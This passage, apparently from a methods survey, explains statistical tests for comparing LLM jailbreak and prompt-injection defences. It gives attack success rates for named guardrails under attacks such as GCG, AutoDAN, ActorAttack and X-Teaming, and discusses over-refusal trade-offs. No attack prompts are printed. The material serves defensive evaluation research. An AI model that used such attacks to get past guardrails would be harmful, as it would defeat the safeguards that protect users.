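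With six keys per group, the sandwich defence lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ASR by 3.2 points (p = 0.013 after Holm's correction for six comparisons). On Qwen3.5-9B, it seemed to raise the ASR by 1.2 points, also with p = 0.013. But the defended and undefended runs used different keys, and even without the defence, Qwen3.5-9B's ASR was 0.75 points higher with the defended group's keys. The draw of the keys therefore accounted for more than half of the apparent harm. On Llama-3.1-8B, the draw hid 1.6 points of the defence's benefit.

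### Matching the runs

The remedy is to use the same keys for both systems, so that each case has the same tool order with and without the defence. For each key, the experimenter subtracts one ASR from the other. If the defence has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, assuming the differences are independent and symmetric around zero. The matched test flips their signs in every possible way and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the real one. The smallest possible p is 2/2^K for K keys, or 0.031 with six keys and 0.008 with eight.

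With eight matched keys, the sandwich defence lowered the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B by 4.6 points on average. The p-value was still only exploratory, because Bounite and Iklassov had started with four keys per group and then extended the experiment. They had fixed each larger design before running it and extended every comparison regardless of its result, but they already knew which effects looked promising. They therefore wrote down a final test in advance and ran it with eight new keys. The changes in ASR were

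−4.0, −4.5, −5.5, −4.8, −4.8, −5.5, −6.0 and −3.5 points.

The average is −4.8. Of the 256 ways to assign the signs, only all minuses and all pluses give an average this far from zero, so p is 2/256, or 0.008. Holm's correction for two comparisons raises p to 0.016. The other comparison was on Qwen3.5-9B, where the ASR rose by 0.3 points (p = 0.125).

The benefit for Llama-3.1-8B doesn't seem to come from the agent doing nothing. In the first pair of single runs, the agent still made at least one tool call in every attack that the sandwich defence stopped, and its success rate on the user's own tasks rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. The benefit didn't carry over to Mistral-Nemo-12B, where the average change under eight matched keys was −0.1 points.

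### How much the extra runs help

Bounite and Iklassov compared the power of the tests by planting effects of known size. They took twelve undefended runs of Llama-3.1-8B, divided them at random into two groups, and changed a random set of successful attacks in one group to failures. The table shows how often each test found the planted effect in 2,000 repetitions.

| Test | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points | 10 points |
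|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar, one run per group | 4.8% | 12.8% | 29.5% | 69.2% | 100% |
| Randomisation, four runs per group | 10.0% | 27.6% | 65.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Randomisation, six runs per group | 21.2% | 74.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Margin, six runs per group | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

McNemar's test does poorly here because two runs of this agent already give different results on about 54 of the 400 cases. With 60 changed cases, a difference is significant only if the split is 39 to 21 or wider, which is a measured gain of at least 4.5 points. Averaging over six runs removes most of this noise.

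The comparison somewhat favours the randomisation test because it uses twelve runs instead of two. All the repetitions also draw on the same twelve runs, and the planted defence blocks the same attacks every time, which a real defence might not. The exact percentages would probably differ for another agent or benchmark, but the ranking of the two tests should hold wherever verdicts vary this much between runs.

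Comparing single runs can also show an effect where there is none. When the experimenters used the benchmark's original tool order, which depends on the hash seed, McNemar's test found an effect in 22.3% of the repetitions for Llama-3.1-8B, although they had planted none. The experiment reused the same few seeds, and some pairs of them differ significantly, so 22.3% is not a general false-positive rate. Still, anyone who compared one of those pairs would have mistaken an effect of the seed for an effect of the defence.

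### Claims about safety and over-refusal

A model can reach an ASR of zero by refusing everything. Developers therefore often claim that a new model or defence refuses both more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. OpenAI's researchers made this claim for o1, a reasoning model, calling it a "Pareto improvement" over earlier models. Beyer and colleagues re-tested the claim by comparing o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used only the results on public datasets and estimated the counts from a published chart.

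| Dataset | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, harmful requests refused | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |

XSTest contains harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon to make it pop. Only the first difference is significant, so these two datasets alone don't support the claim.

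Both tests have to pass because the claim is false if either improvement is missing. Suppose o1 refused more harmful requests but was no better on harmless ones. The first test would probably pass, but the joint claim would be accepted only if the second test gave a false positive, which has a probability of at most 5%. The same holds if o1 improved only on harmless requests. Running each test at the ordinary 5% level therefore keeps the joint claim's false-positive rate at or below 5%, without a correction for running two tests.

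Requiring both tests to succeed lowers power. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement and the two are independent, both succeed only 64% of the time. For a joint power of 80%, each test needs a power of about 89%.

A paired test might still have supported the second half of the claim. o1 wrongly refused 18 of the harmless requests and Claude 28. If Claude also refused at least 13 of o1's 18, McNemar's test would give a significant result (at 13, 15 refused only by Claude and 5 only by o1, p = 0.041). If they shared only 12, the result would not be significant (16 and 6, p = 0.052). The published totals don't show how many requests both models refused.

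The researchers could also have made a weaker claim that was easier to support, that o1 was safer without being materially worse on harmless requests. The 95% interval for o1's advantage on XSTest runs from −1.1 to +9.1 points, so it would have been enough to declare in advance that two points more over-refusal was acceptable. Many papers on defences make this kind of claim but support it only with a non-significant difference in false refusals. Even a large increase can be non-significant in a small sample, so the interval has to exclude every increase that would matter.

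However, the first half of the claim is weaker than it looks because it relied on an automated judge. When people checked the StrongREJECT replies, they found that o1 had refused 92% of the requests and Claude 90% (p = 0.38). The judge had understated Claude's refusals by 11.1 percentage points and o1's by 4.5, and this difference accounts for about three-quarters of the original gap. Beyer and colleagues still consider OpenAI's overall conclusion sound because the company also used larger internal datasets.

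Some papers merge the two measures into a single score. In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) test guardrails on 320 harmful requests and 320 similar but harmless ones. They rank the guardrails by F1, here the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests allowed. The table shows results for three guardrails under the PAIR attack.

| Guardrail | ASR | Harmless requests refused | F1 |
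|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 41.6% | 3.4% | 72.8 |
| WildGuard | 28.4% | 12.2% | 78.9 |
| GuardReasoner | 21.3% | 6.9% | 85.3 |

GuardReasoner is better than WildGuard on both measures, and Fisher's test gives p-values of about 0.04 and 0.03, so the joint claim that it is better on both passes. WildGuard has a higher F1 than Llama Guard 3, but it is significantly better on one measure and significantly worse on the other (p below 0.001 for both). F1 doesn't show this trade-off, and it gives equal weight to harmful and harmless requests, which is unrealistic for most services. If one request in a thousand were an attack of this kind, then for every 7,600 requests, replacing Llama Guard 3 with WildGuard would stop about one more attack and wrongly refuse about 670 more harmless requests.

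## Comparing defences across settings by rank

Most papers test defences in several settings and rank them by average ASR, but a single setting can change that average a lot. In the guardrail tests by Wang and colleagues on Llama-3-8B, SmoothLLM's average of 30.3% is the worst of 13 guardrails, and worse than the 23.7% with no guardrail. SmoothLLM does worse than no guardrail only because of ActorAttack, which succeeded in 89.3% of cases against SmoothLLM and 22.7% without a guardrail. Over the other eight attacks, the average is 23.0% with SmoothLLM and 23.8% without a guardrail.

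An extreme result can also make a defence look better than it usually is. GradientCuff, which looks for signs of a jailbreak inside the target model, has an average ASR of 14.8%, close to WildGuard's 14.3%. The averages are close because of one attack, X-Teaming, where GradientCuff's ASR was 64% and WildGuard's was 96%. Over the other eight attacks, GradientCuff averages 8.6% and WildGuard 4.1%.

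In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) set out a procedure for comparing classification algorithms that became standard in machine learning. He argues against averaging results across datasets because the average means nothing if the results are not comparable, and one outlier can outweigh fair results everywhere else. Attack success rates have this problem. A fall from 4% to 2% halves the number of successful attacks, but changes the average by the same amount as a fall from 92% to 90%. The average is still the right measure if its weights match how often each attack is expected in practice, but few papers choose their attacks that way.

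Demšar's alternative is to rank the results. The sample size is then the number of settings, so each guardrail has nine observations, even though its results come from roughly 2,500 prompts. The tests therefore assess whether differences would hold in further settings, rather than on further prompts.

### Two defences: the Wilcoxon signed-rank test

Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two defences. The experimenter subtracts one ASR from the other in each setting, ranks the differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. Differences of equal absolute size each get the average of their ranks. The table shows this calculation for Llama Guard and GuardReasoner. Here and below, Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner mean the versions that check inputs, unless marked otherwise.

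| Attack | Llama Guard's ASR minus GuardReasoner's (points) | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|
| Manual jailbreaks | +6.2 | 5 |
| GCG | +10.0 | 7 |
| AutoDAN | +2.0 | 3.5 |
| TAP | +11.0 | 8 |
| LLM-Fuzzer | +44.0 | 9 |
| DrAttack | +2.0 | 3.5 |
| MultiJail | +1.5 | 2 |
| ActorAttack | +7.7 | 6 |
| X-Teaming | −1.0 | 1 |

The positive ranks add up to 44 and the negative ones to 1. If the guardrails were equally good, all 2⁹ = 512 ways to assign the signs would be equally likely, as in the test on matched runs. Four of them give a smaller sum of 1 or less, so p = 4/512 = 0.008.

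With more than about 25 settings, a normal approximation replaces the counting. If T is the smaller sum and N the number of settings, then

z = (T − N(N + 1)/4) / √(N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/24),

and the difference is significant at the 5% level when z is below −1.96.

The sign test is simpler and only counts wins. GuardReasoner won under eight of the nine attacks, which gives p = 0.039. The Wilcoxon test gives a lower p-value because GuardReasoner's only loss was also the smallest difference. However, it assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around zero if neither defence is better. The sign test doesn't need that assumption, and it suits cases where the sizes of the differences can't sensibly be compared across settings.

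Some differences are exactly zero. Demšar splits their ranks evenly between the two sums, but the calculations here follow the other common rule and drop those settings.

### More than two defences: average ranks

With more defences, the experimenter ranks all of them within each setting, giving rank 1 to the one with the lowest ASR, and averages each defence's ranks over the settings. The table shows this for the five guardrails from the first section, with ranks in brackets. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, DrAttack splits a request into harmless-looking parts, and MultiJail consists of requests in Bengali.

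| ASR in % (rank) | SmoothLLM | Llama Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner (output) | GuardReasoner (input) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual jailbreaks | 11.5 (5) | 6.2 (4) | 0.4 (2) | 2.3 (3) | 0.0 (1) |
| GCG | 2.0 (2.5) | 10.0 (5) | 2.0 (2.5) | 4.0 (4) | 0.0 (1) |
| AutoDAN | 3.0 (5) | 2.0 (4) | 0.0 (2) | 0.0 (2) | 0.0 (2) |
| TAP | 14.0 (4.5) | 14.0 (4.5) | 3.0 (1.5) | 5.0 (3) | 3.0 (1.5) |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 50.0 (5) | 45.0 (4) | 0.0 (1) | 5.0 (3) | 1.0 (2) |
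| DrAttack | 15.0 (5) | 10.0 (4) | 8.0 (2.5) | 3.0 (1) | 8.0 (2.5) |
| MultiJail | 3.2 (3) | 4.4 (4.5) | 4.4 (4.5) | 2.2 (1) | 2.9 (2) |
| ActorAttack | 89.3 (5) | 22.0 (4) | 15.0 (3) | 10.7 (1) | 14.3 (2) |
| X-Teaming | 85.0 (1) | 91.0 (2) | 96.0 (5) | 95.0 (4) | 92.0 (3) |
| Average ASR | 30.3 | 22.7 | 14.3 | 14.1 | 13.5 |
| Average rank | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 2.44 | 1.89 |

SmoothLLM and Llama Guard have the same average rank, although their average ASRs are 7.6 points apart.

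The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance. If all k defences were equally good, every average rank would be close to (k + 1)/2, which is 3 here. With R_j as the average rank of defence j, the statistic is

χ² = [12N / (k(k + 1))] × [Σ R_j² − k(k + 1)²/4].

For the five guardrails this is 3.6 × (48.654 − 45) = 13.2. A chi-squared distribution with k − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.011. Iman and Davenport showed that this test is too conservative and proposed a corrected statistic,

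F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²),

which follows an F distribution with k − 1 and (k − 1)(N − 1) degrees of freedom. Here it is 8 × 13.16/(36 − 13.16) = 4.61, so p = 0.005. At least one of the guardrails is different from the others.

To find out which ones, Demšar uses the Nemenyi test. Two defences differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

CD = q √(k(k + 1)/(6N)).

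The constant q grows with the number of defences and is 2.728 for five, so the critical difference is 2.03 ranks. GuardReasoner on inputs is 2.11 ranks ahead of both SmoothLLM and Llama Guard, which exceeds the critical difference. No other pair is more than 1.56 ranks apart.

Papers often show such results in a critical-difference diagram, which places the defences along a line by average rank and draws a bar joining those the test can't separate. Here one bar would join WildGuard and the two versions of GuardReasoner, and another would join everything except GuardReasoner on inputs. GuardReasoner on outputs and WildGuard lie under both bars. Demšar warns against concluding that such a method belongs to both groups, because the data don't show which group it belongs to.

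The Friedman test can also be significant when no two algorithms differ significantly. In Demšar's example, with four algorithms on 14 datasets, F was 3.69, above the threshold of 2.85, but the best and worst algorithms were 1.18 ranks apart, less than the critical difference of 1.25.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Five defences form ten pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would raise the chance of at least one false positive far above 5%. The Nemenyi constant already allows for this. Separate Wilcoxon tests need a correction, usually Holm's, which limits the chance of any false positive in the family (the set of tests the correction covers).

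Holm's procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with a threshold of 0.05/(m − i + 1). The first result whose p-value exceeds its threshold, and all later ones, count as non-significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. It finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and counts that result and all earlier ones as significant. The table shows both procedures applied to five invented p-values.

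| p-value | Holm's threshold | Passes Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Passes Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | 0.010 | yes |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | yes | 0.020 | yes |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | no | 0.030 | yes |
| 0.030 | 0.025 | no | 0.040 | yes |
| 0.200 | 0.050 | no | 0.050 | no |

Demšar considers false-discovery methods less suitable for comparing algorithms, because the researcher has to choose an acceptable rate of false discoveries. Holm is the safer choice for a paper's main claims. Benjamini-Hochberg makes more sense for a first screening of many defences, when the promising ones will be tested again. Benjamini-Hochberg also requires the tests to be independent or positively related, while Holm works under any dependence.

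Here are the Wilcoxon tests for all ten pairs of guardrails, with Holm-adjusted p-values, which can be compared directly with 0.05.

| Pair, lower average rank first | p | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner (input), Llama Guard | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| GuardReasoner (output), Llama Guard | 0.027 | 0.25 |
| GuardReasoner (input), SmoothLLM | 0.031 | 0.25 |
| WildGuard, Llama Guard | 0.039 | 0.27 |
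| WildGuard, SmoothLLM | 0.086 | 0.52 |
| GuardReasoner (output), SmoothLLM | 0.098 | 0.52 |
| GuardReasoner (input), WildGuard | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| GuardReasoner (input), GuardReasoner (output) | 0.61 | 1 |
| SmoothLLM, Llama Guard (tied) | 0.73 | 1 |
| GuardReasoner (output), WildGuard | 0.86 | 1 |

Four pairs differ significantly without a correction, but none do with it or with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) presents more powerful corrections for comparing all pairs, but these would not help here because they still require the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/10.

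The Nemenyi test found two differences in the same data, but only narrowly. It also relies on an approximation that Demšar recommends only for more than ten settings and more than five methods. The exact Wilcoxon tests are more trustworthy with nine settings, so I would not conclude that any of these pairs differ on Llama-3-8B.

Making fewer comparisons makes it easier to reach a significant result. If GuardReasoner's developers had planned only to compare their guardrail, applied to inputs, with the other four defences, Holm's correction would cover four tests. The difference from Llama Guard would then be significant (adjusted p = 0.03), but the difference from SmoothLLM would not (0.09). Demšar advises against testing every pair when a researcher only wants to know whether a new method beats the existing ones. But the researcher has to choose that method before seeing the results, because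 picking the winner afterwards involves comparing all the methods, and the correction must cover those comparisons too.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Vicuna-13B, a weaker target with an average ASR of 64.9% without a guardrail. WildGuard and both versions of GuardReasoner each beat SmoothLLM and Llama Guard, and all six differences are significant under both the Nemenyi test and Holm's correction (adjusted p = 0.04). On Llama-3-8B, X-Teaming had reversed the order of these six pairs, which was enough to keep the differences from being significant. The differences among the three leading guardrails aren't significant on either model.

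### How many settings a ranking needs

The exact two-sided Wilcoxon test gives its smallest possible p-value, 2/2^N, when one defence wins in all N settings. With five settings that is 0.0625, the same limit as for McNemar's test with five changed cases. Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of settings needed for significance. Ten defences make 45 pairs, and if one defence beats another in every one of ten settings, the adjusted p-value is 0.088. With 11 settings, it falls to 0.044.

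| Defences | Pairs | Fewest settings, all pairs | Fewest settings, one defence against the rest | Critical difference, 9 settings | Critical difference, 30 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 45 | 11 | 9 | 4.52 | 2.47 |
| 13 | 78 | 12 | 9 | 6.08 | 3.33 |

These are the minimum numbers of settings for a significant result, and a defence that loses in even one setting needs more. With nine settings and ten defences, two average ranks must differ by at least 4.52 to be significantly different, which is about half the range from 1 to 10.

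The full guardrail table has too few attacks to meet these numbers. GradientCuff is the only one of the 13 guardrails with a lower ASR than no guardrail under all nine attacks, so its p-value is 0.0039, the lowest possible with nine attacks. Correcting for 13 tests, one per guardrail, raises this to 0.051, so no guardrail can differ significantly from no guardrail at the 0.05 level, however good it is. Among the 78 pairs of guardrails, the Nemenyi test finds significant differences in seven, five of which involve GuardReasoner on inputs, while Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction can't find any.

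Even a comparison across many settings may not identify a single best defence. Wainer (2016) followed Demšar's procedure in *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* and found no significant difference among the best three algorithms. With 14 methods and 115 datasets, the critical difference in average rank is still about 1.85.

### When other defences change the verdict

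A defence's average rank depends on which other defences are in the table. Adding GradientCuff to the five guardrails raises the critical difference from 2.03 to 2.51. The gap in average rank between GuardReasoner on inputs and SmoothLLM also grows, from 2.11 to 2.50, because GradientCuff sometimes ranks between them. But 2.50 is just under the new critical difference, so the gap is no longer significant, even though neither guardrail's results have changed.

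*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) shows that adding other algorithms to a comparison can make two evenly matched ones appear significantly different. In one example, algorithms A and B each win by 30 points on ten of 20 datasets, so any test that uses only their results gives p = 1. Three more algorithms are then added, all of which rank between A and B on the datasets where B wins and none of which do where A wins. The average ranks of A and B now differ by 1.5, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so B is significantly better under the Nemenyi test.

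The other algorithms in a comparison can also hide a real difference between two algorithms. In a simulation with 20 datasets, a sign test detected such a difference 94% of the time. When the comparison included three much better algorithms, the mean-rank test detected it 4.6% of the time. The three never ranked between the two, so the gap in mean rank stayed the same, but the threshold for significance rose with the number of algorithms.

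The problem also appears in real results. Benavoli and colleagues compared two versions of the naive Bayes classifier on 54 datasets, alongside each possible pair of five other classifiers. The difference between the two versions was significant under the mean-rank test with seven of the ten pairs, but not with the other three. The Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.0002 every time.

A researcher could improve a new defence's average rank relative to a rival's by including several weaker variants of the new defence. The variants tend to lower the rival's rank in settings where the new defence beats it, and they don't change the new defence's rank in settings where it loses, because they finish below it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each pair of defences with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test or the sign test, and correcting for the number of pairs.

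That removes the effect on the p-values but not on the correction. In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) fixed four of 23 classifiers and compared them on 108 datasets alongside every possible set of four others. After Holm's correction, the fixed four showed four different patterns of significant differences among themselves. One pattern appeared with 123 of the 3,876 sets and another with 1,876. By adding enough competitors, a developer can report that a new method is "not significantly worse" than the best one.

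Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose dropping the correction and using a grid that shows the mean difference, the number of wins, ties and losses, and the uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value for each pair of methods. These values stay the same when other methods are added. The grid is a good way to present results, but it orders the methods by average performance, which brings back the problem with outliers. Readers also have to account for the number of tests on their own.

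Researchers can avoid most of this problem by naming the defences and the comparisons before the runs. They can then report the grid for every pair and apply Holm's correction to the planned comparisons.

### The size of a gain, and ties at zero

Ranks don't show how much better one defence is than another. A defence that wins narrowly in nine settings and fails badly in the tenth can have an excellent average rank, and an attacker who is free to choose will use the tenth. GuardReasoner on inputs has the best average rank in the example, yet X-Teaming attacks succeeded against it 92% of the time. A report should therefore give the size of the gains and the highest ASR in any setting alongside the ranking. Against Llama Guard, GuardReasoner's median gain was 6.2 points and its mean gain was 9.3.

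Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, try to build the size into the ranks. They multiply each rank by a weight,

w = (best − worst) / (own − worst),

where the terms are the best, worst and own performance in that setting, with higher values being better. The best method has a weight of 1, and the weight grows as a method gets closer to the worst one. The formula would divide by zero for the worst method itself, so it gets the next-highest weight plus the largest gap between neighbouring weights. They also rescale the critical difference to the spread of the new scores.

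The evidence for MARS consists of six artificial scenarios. In one, method A beats B by 45 points on 20 datasets and loses by one point on 20 others. The two methods tie under ordinary ranking, while MARS ranks A higher, as most users would.

MARS works poorly on the guardrail table. When performance is measured as the share of failed attacks, SmoothLLM scores 94 under LLM-Fuzzer, where its ASR was five points above Llama Guard's, but only 6 under ActorAttack, where its ASR was 67 points above the next-worst method's. The weights become very large when the two worst methods perform similarly and stay small when only one method fails, which is the case MARS is supposed to penalise.

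All five guardrails let through at least 85% of X-Teaming attacks. WildGuard scores 96 under this attack and GuardReasoner on outputs scores 44, although their results differ by one prompt. The X-Teaming score alone makes WildGuard's average worse than Llama Guard's (13.8 against 11.8), even though WildGuard had the lower ASR under seven attacks and the same ASR under an eighth. If one fewer X-Teaming attack had succeeded against WildGuard, its average would have been 5.5. One prompt in about 2,500 therefore reverses the order of two guardrails, although Rajabinasab and colleagues describe the method as robust to a few anomalous results. Ordinary ranks with the gains printed beside them are safer.

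Strong defences create another difficulty because several of them often tie at 0%. Sharing ranks is the standard solution, and a correction to the Friedman statistic allows for the reduced spread. It divides χ² by

1 − Σ(t³ − t) / (N(k³ − k)),

where t is the number of defences in each tie. For the five guardrails this raises χ² from 13.2 to 13.8, which makes little difference.

More importantly, a column full of zeros contains little information but counts as much as any other. AutoDAN succeeded on 2% of prompts without a guardrail and on 0% to 3% with the five guardrails. The difference between three successes in 100 and none isn't significant, but it separates the best-ranked guardrail in that column from the worst. Demšar's procedure assumes that the result in each setting is reliable, and this one isn't. Researchers could decide in advance to leave out settings where the undefended ASR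 is below, say, 10%, or run many more prompts there. Leaving settings out reduces N, so they would need to start with more settings.

### Settings that are not independent

The tests also assume the settings are independent. In the guardrail table, six of the nine attacks start from the same 100 JailbreakBench instructions. If GuardReasoner recognises many of those instructions, it has an advantage in all six columns. All nine columns also share a target model and a judge, so a quirk of either could favour the same guardrail in every column.

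A cautious researcher could average the six columns into one, which would leave four settings and a smallest possible p-value of 0.125. This probably goes too far, since the six attacks work in very different ways and the guardrails' results vary widely between them. The effective number of independent settings is somewhere between four and nine, so the p-values above are too small by an unknown amount. Adding the Vicuna results to make 18 settings would make this problem worse, because the manual jailbreaks, MultiJail and ActorAttack use the same prompts on both models. A better design would use different requests for each attack, and several target models.

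No test can correct for a biased choice of settings. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with a deliberately useless method for classifying time series, which discards the first quarter of each series. The method beat the standard one on all 20 hand-picked datasets, a result for which a sign test would give p = 0.000002. Across all 85 datasets in the archive, it won by at least one percentage point on 19 and lost or drew on the other 66.

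Even honest researchers tend to develop a method on the benchmarks they later report. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues therefore doubt that benchmark results are a random sample from any population, and prefer to read the p-value as a description of how consistent the differences were. This is often the more defensible reading for jailbreak attacks, because researchers usually choose them for being well known or having public code.

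### Counting the settings with a real gain

Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, estimate the number of tested settings in which one method is really better. Their method does not assume that the settings are a random sample. The researcher first runs an ordinary statistical test on the individual prompts in each setting.

Simply counting the significant results is misleading. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 independent datasets on which two algorithms were equally good, and in 96% of the simulations at least one dataset showed a significant difference. Their method instead gives a lower limit on the number of settings with a real gain. It sorts the N p-values and checks, for u = 1, 2, 3 and so on, whether there is enough evidence that at least u settings have one. The version based on Bonferroni's correction calculates

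p(u) = (N − u + 1) × (the u-th smallest p-value),

and the count is the last u before p(u) first exceeds 0.05. The chance of overstating the true number is then at most 5%, whether or not the settings are independent.

A second version uses Fisher's method of combining p-values. It compares −2 Σ ln p, summed from the u-th smallest p-value to the largest, with a chi-squared distribution with 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom. This can detect many small gains that are not significant individually. In a comparison of two grammar parsers on seven datasets, only two differences were individually significant. The Bonferroni version counted one dataset with a gain, and Fisher's version counted five. But Fisher's version requires independent settings. When some of the simulated datasets were correlated, it reported gains that did not exist 23% of the time, against 5% for the Bonferroni version. The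 Bonferroni version is therefore the appropriate one for settings that share prompts or a target model.

One-sided Fisher's exact tests comparing GuardReasoner with Llama Guard give p-values below 0.001 for manual jailbreaks, LLM-Fuzzer, ActorAttack and GCG, and 0.0047 for TAP. The next-smallest is 0.20, for MultiJail. The formula gives 5 × 0.0047 = 0.023 at u = 5 and 4 × 0.20 = 0.80 at u = 6. GuardReasoner is therefore better against at least five of the nine attacks, and Holm's procedure identifies these as the five with the smallest p-values.

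The Wilcoxon test with Holm's correction did not separate these two guardrails. The count does separate them because it uses all the prompts and applies only to the nine attacks in the table, not to new ones. For GuardReasoner against WildGuard, the count is zero.

The count leaves out losses, so researchers should also run it for settings where the defence does worse. SmoothLLM is better than no guardrail against at least one attack, GCG, where it cut the ASR from 13% to 2%, but worse against at least two, ActorAttack and the manual jailbreaks. The tests must also be one-sided, or the count can include losses as gains. For example, when Dror and colleagues compared two part-of-speech taggers across 23 languages, Holm's procedure picked out six languages, but the tagger under study was less accurate in three of them.

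## Comparing defences with Bayesian models

None of the tests described so far gives the probability that one defence is better than another, or that the two are equally good. Bayesian methods give both, but they need a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each possible ASR was before the evaluation. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the results into a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible ASR is afterwards.

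### Two defences and two kinds of answer

Suppose an attack succeeds on 4 of 100 prompts against defence A and on 9 of another 100 against defence B. A uniform prior treats every ASR from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After k successes in n cases, the posterior is then a Beta distribution with mean m = (k + 1)/(n + 2) and variance m(1 − m)/(n + 3). This gives 4.9% for A, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and 9.8% for B, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The difference has a mean of 4.9 points and a standard deviation of √(2.1² + 2.9²) ≈ 3.6 points. If it is roughly normal, the probability that A has the lower ASR is about 0.91. (An exact calculation gives 0.92.)

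A two-proportion z-test on the same counts gives p = 0.15, the chance of a gap at least this large between two equally good defences. The 0.91 is the probability that A is better, given these results and a uniform prior. With a uniform prior and a reasonably large sample, this probability is close to 1 − p/2, which is 0.92 here. Someone who names a winner whenever either defence has more than a 0.95 probability of being better would pick one of two equal defences about 10% of the time, twice as often as with the usual two-sided test at the 5% level.

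"Better" here includes better by as little as a hundredth of a point. A practical-equivalence range, called the region of practical equivalence (ROPE) in the Bayesian literature, sets how large a difference must be to matter. With a range of 2 points either way, the posterior probability is 0.79 that A is better by more than 2 points, 0.18 that the two are practically equivalent, and 0.03 that B is better by more than 2 points.

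| Range | A better | Equivalent | B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | | 0.09 |
| ±1 point | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| ±2 points | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| ±5 points | 0.49 | 0.51 | under 0.01 |

A common rule is to accept a conclusion only if its probability is above 0.95. None of the three conclusions passes that threshold here, so the question stays open. The threshold makes sense if a wrong conclusion is 20 times as bad as no conclusion. A company that has to install one of the two defences today should simply choose A if they cost the same.

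Showing that two defences are equivalent takes a lot of data. If both had an observed ASR of 4% on 100 prompts, the probability that their true ASRs are within 2 percentage points of each other would be only 0.49. Raising that probability to 0.95 would take about 740 prompts per defence. When both defences face the same prompts, the experimenter can manage with somewhat fewer by putting the prior on the shares of the four possible outcomes (the prompt beats both, only A, only B or neither).

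### The case against significance tests

Demšar and colleagues later argued against significance tests, including those in his own procedure, in *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016). The paper objects that researchers want the probability of a hypothesis given the data, which a p-value does not provide. It also argues that no two algorithms are exactly equal, so a test with a large enough sample will reject the null hypothesis however small the difference. Its third objection is that a non-significant result supports no conclusion.

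They illustrate the second point with two classifiers on a hepatitis dataset. With 15 measurements of the difference in accuracy, p was 0.077, and with all 100 it was 0.048. The result became "significant" although nearly all the differences were below one percentage point. With differences of up to one point either way counted as practically equivalent, the Bayesian analysis put the probability of equivalence at 1.

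Across 540 comparisons (ten pairs of classifiers on 54 datasets), a t-test found 199 significant differences. The Bayesian version of the test found a practical difference in 142 of these, equivalence in 6 and no clear result in 51. It also found equivalence in 74 of the 341 non-significant comparisons, though 40 of those came from one pair, a decision-tree method and a slight variant of it.

Much of this improvement comes from using the range, not from Bayes' rule. With the prior that Benavoli and colleagues use for single datasets, the posterior has the same numbers as the ordinary t-test. A frequentist who checks whether a confidence interval lies entirely inside or outside the range would reach similar conclusions. Arawjo built evalstats on frequentist methods, while granting that Bayesian methods are better founded in small samples and that their results are closer to what people mistakenly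 take confidence intervals to mean. The stronger reason to use a Bayesian model for defences is that it can combine results from many settings.

### What carries over from classifiers

Researchers usually test classifiers by cross-validation. They split a dataset into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. The training sets overlap heavily, so the ten results are correlated. This correlation cannot be estimated from the data, so the correlated t-test of Benavoli and colleagues assumes it equals the share of data in the test part, which is 0.1 with ten parts.

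A warning in the system prompt or a ready-made filter is not retrained for each part of a benchmark, so this correlation doesn't exist. Applying the correction to 100 independent prompts would needlessly widen the interval about 3.5 times. Verdicts on defences are correlated in other ways, through shared prompts, attacks and target models, but the correlated t-test doesn't correct for those correlations. The test would be appropriate only if the experimenter retrained a defence, such as a filter, on each set of folds.

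The Bayesian signed-rank test, the counterpart of the Wilcoxon test, does carry over, because it needs only one difference per setting.

1. Take the difference between the defences in each setting, and add one imaginary setting with a difference of zero. This pseudo-observation is the prior, and it counts half as much as a real setting.
2. Draw random weights for all of these, adding up to 1.
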